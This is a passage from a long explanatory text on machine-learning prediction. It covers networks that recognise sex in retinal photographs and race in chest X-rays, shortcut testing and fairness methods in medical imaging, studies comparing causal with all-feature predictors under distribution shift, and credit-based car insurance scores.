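A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc and the fovea, a small pit that gives sharp central vision. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 both on 12,026 new UK Biobank patients and on 999 new EyePACS patients. Both sources had also supplied training data, so this was not a full external validation.

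*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that a team of clinicians trained on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, using Google software that requires no programming. On later photographs from UK Biobank, the AUROC was 0.93 and the accuracy was 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different camera, the accuracy was 78.6%. Eye disease seems to explain most of the drop, because the network was right for 85.4% of the Moorfields patients with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of those with a diseased one. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports a lower AUROC, 0.80, in a varied group of clinic patients.

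A flaw in the data could explain these results only if it linked sex to the photographs in several collections, so an anatomical difference is more likely. Sex affects the body in many ways, so predicting it from the retina would be anticausal prediction, like inferring flu from a fever, although nobody knows which effect of sex the models detect.

### The search for an anatomical difference

Poplin and colleagues made saliency maps for each prediction. Ophthalmologists who did not know what the networks were predicting examined 100 images and found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. However, the maps came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that achieved 0.97. Like the maps of the COVID-19 networks, they did not show what information the networks used.

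Yamashita and colleagues measured the retina directly. They combined features such as the colour around the optic disc and the angles of blood vessels to predict sex, and reached an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's photographs had more green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. But Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, point out that Yamashita's team tested about 40 measurements without allowing for differences that would appear by chance in so many tests.

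To avoid this problem, Delavari and colleagues used separate images for each stage. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs and used maps of its predictions to guess which features might differ. They tried out these guesses on 100 further photographs, then tested the most promising ones on another 400. Men had a darker area around the optic disc and a vessel network with more branches. These differences are small. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, then

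AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *z*. The largest difference they found, *d* = 0.30, gives an AUROC of only 0.58. Even if all five of the differences they reported were independent, combining them would give about 0.65. Reaching 0.97 with a single measurement would require *d* = 2.7.

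Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained an image generator to change one visual property at a time, so that experts could see which changes affected a network's prediction. Making the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible raised the predicted chance that the patient was male, whereas earlier research had suggested the opposite. The experts suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in this dataset, so part of the signal may not hold in other populations. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

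The generator also revealed a confounder in another task. A network that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye gave a higher risk when the generator thickened the patient's eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the network had probably learned to associate make-up with the patient's sex and age. Before anyone noticed the effect of eyeliner, this network's predictions would have seemed as hard to explain as the retinal network's.

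### Race in X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a third from Emory University in Atlanta). On new patients from the collection it was trained on, each network had an AUROC of at least 0.97 for each of the three groups studied (Asian, Black and White patients). On the other two collections, the networks' AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. A network for chest CT scans had an AUROC of 0.96 on new patients from its own dataset, and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others.

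Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were recognising by testing whether other information about the patients could also predict race, and whether the networks could still predict it from damaged images.

| Information given to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without the brightness that shows bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
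| Chest X-ray reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

The networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, one ninth of the X-ray was nearly as informative as the whole. The networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise these images as X-rays.

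These tests make it unlikely that body mass index or the recorded diagnoses explain the result. However, a network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUROC of only 0.75, possibly because the mix of diseases does help prediction or because rebalancing the data left fewer images for training. The tests also cannot rule out a cause that nobody recorded.

### How staff took the image

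Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the networks do not rely on local differences in how staff take images, because accuracy was also high at other hospitals. They note that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". They also found that the networks remained accurate when all the images came from one machine or one hospital location.

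Later work casts doubt on that presumption. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter as evidence that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-rays, contribute substantially to the recognition of race. According to its title, Lotter's study also found that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias.

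Lang and colleagues found a possible example with their image generator. Placing the collarbones higher relative to the lungs lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black. Collarbones tend to look higher in front-to-back X-rays, which staff often take at the bedside of patients who cannot stand. White patients were relatively more common among these X-rays in the training data, so the network may have learned a pattern in who received which kind of X-ray. The experts had expected more of these X-rays among Black patients, who are admitted to hospital more often. Making the bones more visible raised the predicted chance that a patient was Black. The experts warned against assuming a biological cause, because the data did not cover environmental influences on bone.

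*RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, concludes that networks recognize race largely through non-biological confounders. The evidence from collarbones and X-ray direction does not establish this, because a difference between groups of images does not show how much of a network's accuracy depends on it. A mixture of causes could explain why networks can still recognize race after the images are degraded in many different ways.

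### Recognising an attribute and using it

As with the scanner in the hip X-rays, showing that a network can recognise race does not show that a disease model uses it. To investigate this, researchers often start by replacing the last step of a trained disease network and training only the new step to predict the attribute. If this works, the network's internal numbers **encode** the attribute.

A network trained to detect disease can encode much less about race than a network trained to predict race can find in the images. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to detect diseases, then tried to predict race from its internal numbers. The AUROC was 0.64, compared with at least 0.97 for the networks that Gichoya and colleagues had trained to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen also describe studies by Glocker and colleagues, in which networks trained to detect a single disease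 encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs, which cannot have learned any link between race and disease.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different outcomes for different groups. They did not test this in their experiments but relied on earlier findings that chest X-ray models underdiagnose Black patients, more often classifying them as healthy when they are ill. Sutariya and Petersen report that such disparities tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

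### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) propose changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checking whether its errors change too. Their main example is a network that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs), with age as the attribute.

Brown and colleagues start with a network that has two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, which share everything except the last step. During training, each output sends corrections back to the shared part, and the corrections from the age output are multiplied by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared part encode age more strongly, zero gives an ordinary disease network, and a negative number makes the shared part discard information about age. They use 25 different numbers and train five networks with each.

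They then measured how strongly each of the 125 networks encoded age by freezing the shared part and training a new output to predict age. Typical errors ranged from about 6 years, the best a network trained only to predict age could do, to nearly 14 years, no better than guessing the average age.

They then measured unfairness by estimating how the chance of detection changed with age among patients with effusion, and how the chance of a false alarm changed with age among patients without it. The average size of the two slopes, *s*, is zero if neither chance changes steadily with age. Over Δ years, the error rates differ by a factor of roughly *e*^(*s*Δ), so *s* = 0.01 means a difference of about 10% per decade.

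Finally, they checked whether the networks that encoded age more weakly were fairer. They repeated the whole procedure after removing some training images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion.

| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | AUROC for effusion | Correlation of age-prediction error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
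| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Link removed | approximately none | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer, which Brown and colleagues take as a sign of a shortcut. The correlation was strongest where they had strengthened the link, as expected if the test works. The amount of age information alone was a poor predictor of fairness. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced, but by 47% when the link was strong.

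Brown and colleagues found a shortcut through race in a network that detects enlarged hearts, and some of the alternative networks were fairer without being less accurate. For acne, they found no significant evidence of a shortcut, although patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions and the network missed more cases in older people. The correlation for acne was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion in the original data, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The test detects whether a shortcut is present but, as they acknowledge, does not measure how much harm it does.

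### Removing the information

If an attribute acts as a shortcut, developers can try to train a network that doesn't encode it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using six training methods and four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex combined with race. They compared how often the networks missed disease in different groups. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly generally had larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. This result is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding because the study compares networks trained on the same data.

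On new patients from the same hospital, removing demographic information from the networks often made error rates more equal between groups. When networks were trained in the ordinary way to detect enlarged hearts, the share of cases they missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some of the alternative methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But when the task was to identify X-rays with no abnormality, networks with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups.

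Fairness also did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared ways for developers to choose a network when they can test only at their own hospital. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps elsewhere, on average over 42 settings, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at that hospital. This supports removing information about the attribute if a network will be used in many places. The evidence is thinner for race, because only one of the five outside collections recorded it.

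MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes one of the researchers, Haoran Zhang, advising hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough.

A simpler method is to remove parts of the image. Sutariya and Petersen either cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs or blacked out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert.

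| Image | AUROC for race | AUROC for diseases | Average difference in disease AUROC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a rectangle | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Surroundings blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping reduced the encoding slightly with almost no loss of accuracy. Blacking out the surroundings reduced it more but made the diagnoses worse and left the gap between groups unchanged. Less encoding therefore does not guarantee more equal performance. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, neither method changed the encoding much.

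### When an attribute should affect the diagnosis

Whether developers should remove the information depends partly on why the recorded frequency of a disease differs between groups. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. At one hospital, the disease affects 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones. At another, it affects 20% of patients in each of two racial groups, A and B, but doctors miss half the cases in group B and record those patients as healthy. The two groups at each hospital are the same size. The table shows the risk for patients who have the sign.

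| Patients with the sign | True risk | Model that uses the group | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Younger | 14% | 14% | 50% |
| Group A | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Group B | 67% | 33% | 50% |

At the first hospital, the model that uses age estimates everyone's risk correctly. But if doctors act on risks above 30%, it will flag none of the younger patients who have the disease, while the model that ignores age will flag 80% of the ill patients in both age groups. Ignoring age equalizes the error rates, but only by estimating younger patients' risk at over three times its true level. At the second hospital, the model that uses the group repeats the doctors' mistakes, and the model that ignores it only partly corrects them. The model that uses the group would look better calibrated at both hospitals when tested against each hospital's own records. Choosing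 between the models therefore requires evidence about how the doctors made their diagnoses.

Brown and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes use demographic attributes, since breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. But in their own test they treat race as a social category, and a model's use of it as a likely shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues think a model's reliance on an attribute should ideally match the attribute's true causal effect. They add that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and that such links vary between places and over time. In their view, the people who deploy a model should decide whether it may use race as a proxy for these causes.

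Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can remove information about race from medical images, because models can still predict race from badly degraded ones. They recommend recording patients' race in imaging datasets and checking every model's performance by race, sex and age. The later results on cropping and retraining suggest that developers can at least reduce how strongly models encode race, but hospitals would still need those checks to find out whether patients benefit.

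Doctors' beliefs about what an image can show would have misled them about both sex and race. Ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas, so they could reasonably have dismissed a prediction of sex that turned out to work on new patients. Radiologists widely assumed that nobody could recognise race in an X-ray, so they had no reason to check whether a diagnostic model was using it.

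## Sixteen prediction tasks comparing causal features with all features

In the studies of medical images, researchers tried to stop networks from using one suspect kind of information, such as a patient's race or the area outside the lungs. A more drastic remedy is to let a model use only features that cause the outcome. Many machine-learning researchers have expected such models to work better in new places than models that use all features. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and found that the causal models did not work better on any of them.

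### Why causes might be safer

Suppose that sun exposure and genes cause skin cancer in the same way everywhere. People with the same exposure and genes then have the same risk in every country, even if sunbathing is much more common in some countries than in others. A model that predicts from these two causes would not need adjusting for each country. A tumour's appearance is a less dependable predictor because it may also vary with skin tone.

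The general assumption is that causal mechanisms are **invariant**. The probability of the outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when other things change. If so, the rule that uses only the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error:

*f*ᶜ = argmin (over *f*) max (over *Q*) E[ℓ(*Y*, *f*(*X*)) | *Q*]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is its average in setting *Q*. The settings include every way of forcing the features *X* to new values without changing the process that produces the outcome *Y*. The causal rule *f*ᶜ is the rule *f* whose highest average penalty across these settings is lowest. A rule that gives weight to an effect of the outcome can be wrong by an unlimited amount, because a setting can force that effect arbitrarily far from its usual value.

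This holds only if the data include every direct cause, no hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and the new setting differs only through changes to the features. The worst case is also a demanding standard, because it allows for arbitrarily large changes. Someone who uses a model in a neighbouring state will probably not encounter changes that large, and another model may do better when the changes are small.

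Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through an example with two causes, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and two symptoms, *X*₃ and *X*₄:

*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + noise,  *X*₃ = *Y* + noise,  *X*₄ = *Y* + noise

Because each noise term has a variance of 1, the first symptom, the second symptom and the sum of the causes are three equally good estimates of *Y*. The best model averages them, which reduces the average squared error from 1 for the causes alone to 1/3. In the new setting, *X*₃ is higher by *t* for the same value of *Y*, which raises the model's prediction by *t*/3 and adds *t*²/9 to the error.

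| Features used | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and *X*₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all four features is best until *t* reaches about 1.2. Using the causes alone becomes better than using all four only when *t* reaches about 2.4, which is more than a standard deviation of *X*₃. For large shifts, using the causes and *X*₄ is best, but to choose those features a developer would have to know in advance which symptom would change.

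Some methods are designed to learn from the data which relationships are stable. The best known is **invariant risk minimisation** (IRM), which trains a model on several settings at once. The model converts the features into a new set of numbers and applies a final classifier to them. IRM minimises the total error, on the condition that the same final classifier is the best possible one in every training setting. This should make the model less likely to use something like the scanner tag if the tag means different things at different training hospitals. IRM does not protect against kinds of change that are absent from the training data. In Kostin and colleagues' example, if the training settings differ only in *X*₁, IRM produces the ordinary model that uses all four features.

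### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

Each of the 16 datasets covers people from several domains, such as regions or schools. Nastl and Hardt fitted models on some domains, then tested them on new cases from those domains and on cases from a domain they had left out. The table describes seven of the tasks. The arguably causal features include the causal ones.

| Outcome | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
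|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Region (New England left out) | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education (no high school diploma left out) | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | Region (the South left out) | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | Weight (overweight and obese people left out) | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance (Medicare patients left out) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
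| Correct answer in an online learning tool | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their arguably causal features include these, along with features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and features with a plausible but uncertain effect. They called a feature anticausal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. They based these classifications on published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner.

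For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status (marital stress seems to raise the risk). The arguably causal set added features such as obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking. These affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also gives people a reason to eat better, and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. The anticausal features were high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and current health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to obtain.

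These lists do not closely match the direct causes in the theory. Obesity is surely closer to the mechanism of diabetes than marital status is, but the strict definition excludes it. For death in hospital, the five causal features were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which leave out how ill the patient is. The arguably causal set is therefore the fairer test, although it may also omit direct causes that nobody recorded.

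For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods meant to withstand distribution shift. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, they added IRM and four other methods based on causal ideas. They tried 50 configurations of each method and kept the one most accurate on held-back data from the training domains, since a developer may have no data from the new place. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 468,000 for further checks.

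### All features did best

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The models with arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only causal features in every task. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. The advantage of using more features varied widely between tasks. Out-of-domain accuracy for income ranged from roughly 60% to 80% depending on the features, while for diabetes, predicting the most common outcome for everyone was only about one percentage point less accurate than the best model.

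Restricting models to causal features didn't make their accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from old domains to new ones with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the model predicted that everyone would survive and so had little accuracy to lose.

Five tasks had anticausal features. In all five, these features alone did no better in domain than the constant guess, and in two they did extremely badly out of domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but part of the explanation may be that accuracy depends only on yes-or-no answers, so a feature can be informative without improving accuracy by itself. Suppose someone has a 12% risk of diabetes, and obesity and high blood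 pressure each triple the odds. Either one alone raises the risk to 29%, so the best answer is still "no". Together they raise it to 55%, and the best answer becomes "yes".

The same applies to the causal-only models, which may have ranked people usefully even where they gave everyone the same answer. Nastl and Hardt obtained similar results with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, but balanced accuracy is also calculated from yes-or-no answers. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about AUROC or calibration.

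None of the specialised causal methods beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search the data for causes usually found none. The PC algorithm, one of the oldest, found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. In the unemployment task, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, although this is a consequence of being unemployed.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Subsets significantly beat the full set only in the online learning task, and all of those subsets lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so a reviewer judging features by plausibility would have kept that feature. Nastl and Hardt could not explain why removing it helped.

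*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) found a similar result in intensive care. It trained models on patients aged 75 or under and tested them on older ones. Its model was accurate with only direct causes, but did better with all the variables.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with identical features have the outcome equally often in both, then the best prediction for each person is the same in both. A developer should then use every available feature to approximate that prediction as closely as possible. Ten of the 16 tasks come from national surveys in which people in every domain answered the same questions, so they probably contain few features like the scanner tag, which reflect how data were collected locally.

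They accept that causal methods may be useful elsewhere, and mention the pneumonia model as one possibility. Another is Nestor and colleagues' study of hospital deaths, which trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell sharply when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. It fell much less when the researchers first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily measurement counted as one feature.

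### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks do not meet the conditions of the theory. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, three tasks with especially large performance gaps between causal features and all features. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, had links to the outcome that varied greatly between domains, while the links for many non-causal features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or hidden confounders were distorting the links.

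A third possibility is that the link between one cause and the outcome can change, even if the mechanism does not, if another cause becomes more common among people who have the first. The theory requires only that the link between the outcome and all its direct causes together stay stable.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features win:

*y* = *ax* + *s*(*br*) + noise

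Here *x* is the causal feature, *r* is a non-causal one (they used several), and *s* is 1 in the training data. They tested linear models on new data with *s* = 1 and with *s* = −1, which reverses the association between *r* and the outcome. The table gives the average squared errors for these two values of *s* and two in between, when *a* = *b* = 1, *x* and *r* are independent, and all the variances are 1.

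| *s* in the new setting | Model with *x* only | Model with *x* and *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 (half as strong) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

In this setup, the larger model has the lower error as long as more than half of the original association survives, whatever the value of *b*. Its error is 3 higher than the smaller model's if the association fully reverses, but only 1 lower if nothing changes. If these are the only two possibilities, the larger model has the lower expected error when the chance of reversal is below 25%.

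The equation calculates *y* from *r*, so *r* could just as well be a second cause whose effect changes sign. The simulation therefore supports using stable features, whether or not they are causes. Machlanski and colleagues would probably agree, since they stress that non-causal relationships can be stable and suggest that Nastl and Hardt should have checked the stability of their causal features before using them. A developer who has no outcomes from the new place cannot check stability there, but can check it across the training domains. One of the search algorithms that Nastl and Hardt tried does this, and it returned causes in only one of six tasks.

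Causal knowledge may be more useful as a guide than as a strict filter. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal diagram to help build new features from existing ones. Under artificial changes that preserved the causal mechanisms, the system lost a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-guided methods. On American census data, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018.

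### Hidden confounders

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of all-features models to hidden confounders that vary between domains. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If the data omit those policies, the link between income and food stamps can differ from state to state, even though income is a cause of receiving them. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by acting as a proxy for the missing policies.

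An invented example, limited to poor households, shows how. In areas with generous welfare offices, 60% of these households receive food stamps, compared with 30% in areas with strict offices. The share living in generous areas is 80% in the training state and 20% in the new one. A model whose only feature is poverty predicts 54% in both states, but the true figure in the new state is 36%. A second model also uses whether the household gets help with heating bills, which the offices decide separately and give to 80% of poor households in generous areas and 20% in strict ones. This model predicts 58% for households that get the help and 45% for the rest. Fewer households get it in the new state, so the average prediction there falls to 49%, which is closer to the true figure but still too high.

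In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with a feature in every domain but falls with it in a model fitted to the pooled data. A hidden confounder causes this reversal, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved predictions in new domains.

They also compared five methods on eight of the tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. Group DRO trains a model to do well on the group where its error is largest, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. The table gives average accuracy (%) in and out of domain.

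| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

The strictly causal features did worst out of domain with every method. Arguably causal features and all features gave much closer results, and three of the five methods did slightly better out of domain with only the arguably causal features. These results are averages over five random configurations of each method, so careful tuning might change the order. They support Nastl and Hardt's case against using only a narrow set of causal features more strongly than their advice to use all features.

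The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known. Their estimates were between 1.8 and 2.2 in seven of the eight datasets. These values cannot be correct, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. Even accurate estimates would not distinguish a hidden confounder from a change in the mechanism. The researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders in the real datasets. Their explanation is plausible for food stamps and similar outcomes, but they have not shown that it accounts for the results.

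### A gene and a protein in Alzheimer's disease

Some epidemiologists have recommended causal predictors for medical models. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to predict Alzheimer's disease. One uses a gene variant, APOE ε4, that raises the risk of the disease. The other uses the level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which rises as a result of the disease. If the variant is more common in a second population, its carriers should still have the same risk, so the first model stays calibrated. The second model probably does not, because the risk implied by a given tau level depends on how common the disease is, just as the risk implied by a fever depends on how common the infection is.

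This is an argument against using tau alone, not against including it in a model with the gene. Suppose that 30% of carriers and 10% of other people have the disease, and that tau is high in 80% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it, whatever their genes. Developers fit three models in a population where 20% are carriers, then use them in one where 50% are.

| Features | Calibrated in the new population? | Average squared error there |
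|---|---|---|
| Gene only | Yes | 0.150 |
| Tau only | No (predicts 57% instead of 67% when tau is high) | 0.094 |
| Gene and tau | Yes | 0.085 |

The combined model stays calibrated because it accounts for the variable that changed. Even the miscalibrated tau model has a smaller error than the gene model, since tau is much more informative. This may help explain why anticausal features could do badly alone in Nastl and Hardt's tests but improve a model that already had causal features.

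Piccininni and colleagues recommend using the outcome's effects as well as its causes when developers know the causal diagram well. They simulated 100,000 datasets and compared logistic regressions with different features. In the datasets where they could score every method, the average calibration error was 0.0196 for the Markov blanket, 0.0198 for all 24 features and 0.0221 for the direct causes alone. The higher error for the direct causes probably does not mean that they gave wrong risks, because the researchers had generated the outcome from those causes with a logistic formula, so that regression had exactly the right form. Random error in measuring calibration could explain the difference. They tested each model on data from the same population it was developed in, so the simulation does not show which features work best in other populations.

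In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) found 18 papers on methods for building clinical models that stay accurate in new populations. Several of the papers use causal diagrams. They report that developers rarely use such methods, and they call for comparisons on real data.

### Which features suit which kind of shift

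These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different changes.

| What changes | Consequence for the choice of features |
|---|---|
| How common each combination of features is | A sufficiently good model with all features remains the best (Nastl and Hardt) |
| How common a cause is | Models with that cause stay calibrated, but a model with only an effect may not (Piccininni and colleagues) |
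| How a non-causal feature relates to the outcome | Causes alone win if the change is large enough (Kostin and colleagues; Machlanski and colleagues) |
| How common a hidden confounder is | Observed causes may become unreliable, and non-causal proxies can help (Reddy and colleagues) |
| How the causes produce the outcome | Neither choice comes with a guarantee |

The last kind of change is common in social data. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. The shortcuts in chest X-rays belong in the third row, since the link between a hospital's equipment and disease can disappear or reverse when another hospital uses the network.

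A developer often doesn't know which change to expect, but a few cases with known outcomes from the new setting can help. Kostin and colleagues propose fitting several candidate models on the old data, each with a different set of features, and using the new cases to choose or combine them. They prove that the number of new cases needed to tell two models apart is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their average squared errors. A large shift therefore takes few cases to detect. When the models' errors are close, many more cases are needed, but choosing the wrong model also adds less error.

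## Credit records used to price car insurance

American car insurers largely do what Nastl and Hardt recommend, using whatever features improve their predictions unless the law forbids it. Since the mid-1990s, they have used drivers' credit records. Late bill payments don't cause collisions, so a credit record has little face validity as a predictor of insurance claims. It still predicts them, and insurers, regulators and legislators disagree about whether that is enough to justify using it.

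### How insurers build the scores

A credit-based insurance score summarises a person's credit record as a single number. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), lists the usual inputs, including late payments, bankruptcies, how close people are to their credit limits, recent applications for credit and the age of their accounts. Insurers use the score to predict the number or cost of a customer's claims, not whether the customer will pay the premium.

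To build a score, developers collect past policies, each with the customer's credit record at the start and the claims that followed. Many models predict the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. Premiums already reflect age, driving record and other standard factors. If they do so accurately, a credit feature that predicts a high loss ratio contains information the insurer was not yet using.

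Credit records help insurers predict costs. An insurer that predicts costs more accurately can find drivers its competitors overcharge and offer them a lower price. By 2007, the fifteen largest car insurers all used credit scores.

### How well the scores predict claims

The FTC obtained data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 from five insurers, which together had 27% of the market in 2000. It divided customers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much per year of cover on the lowest-scoring tenth as on the highest-scoring tenth. Controlling for age, driving history and other standard factors reduced the ratio only to 1.7.

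The table gives this ratio for four types of cover.

| Type of cover | Standard factors controlled | Race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income also controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.7 | slightly higher |
| Injury to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to the customer's car | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft, fire, vandalism and similar losses | 1.95 | 1.74 |

Customers with low scores made more claims, but their claims were about the same size as everyone else's, except under the last type of cover. Those claims were larger, perhaps because these customers' cars are stolen more often and a theft costs more than most other losses.

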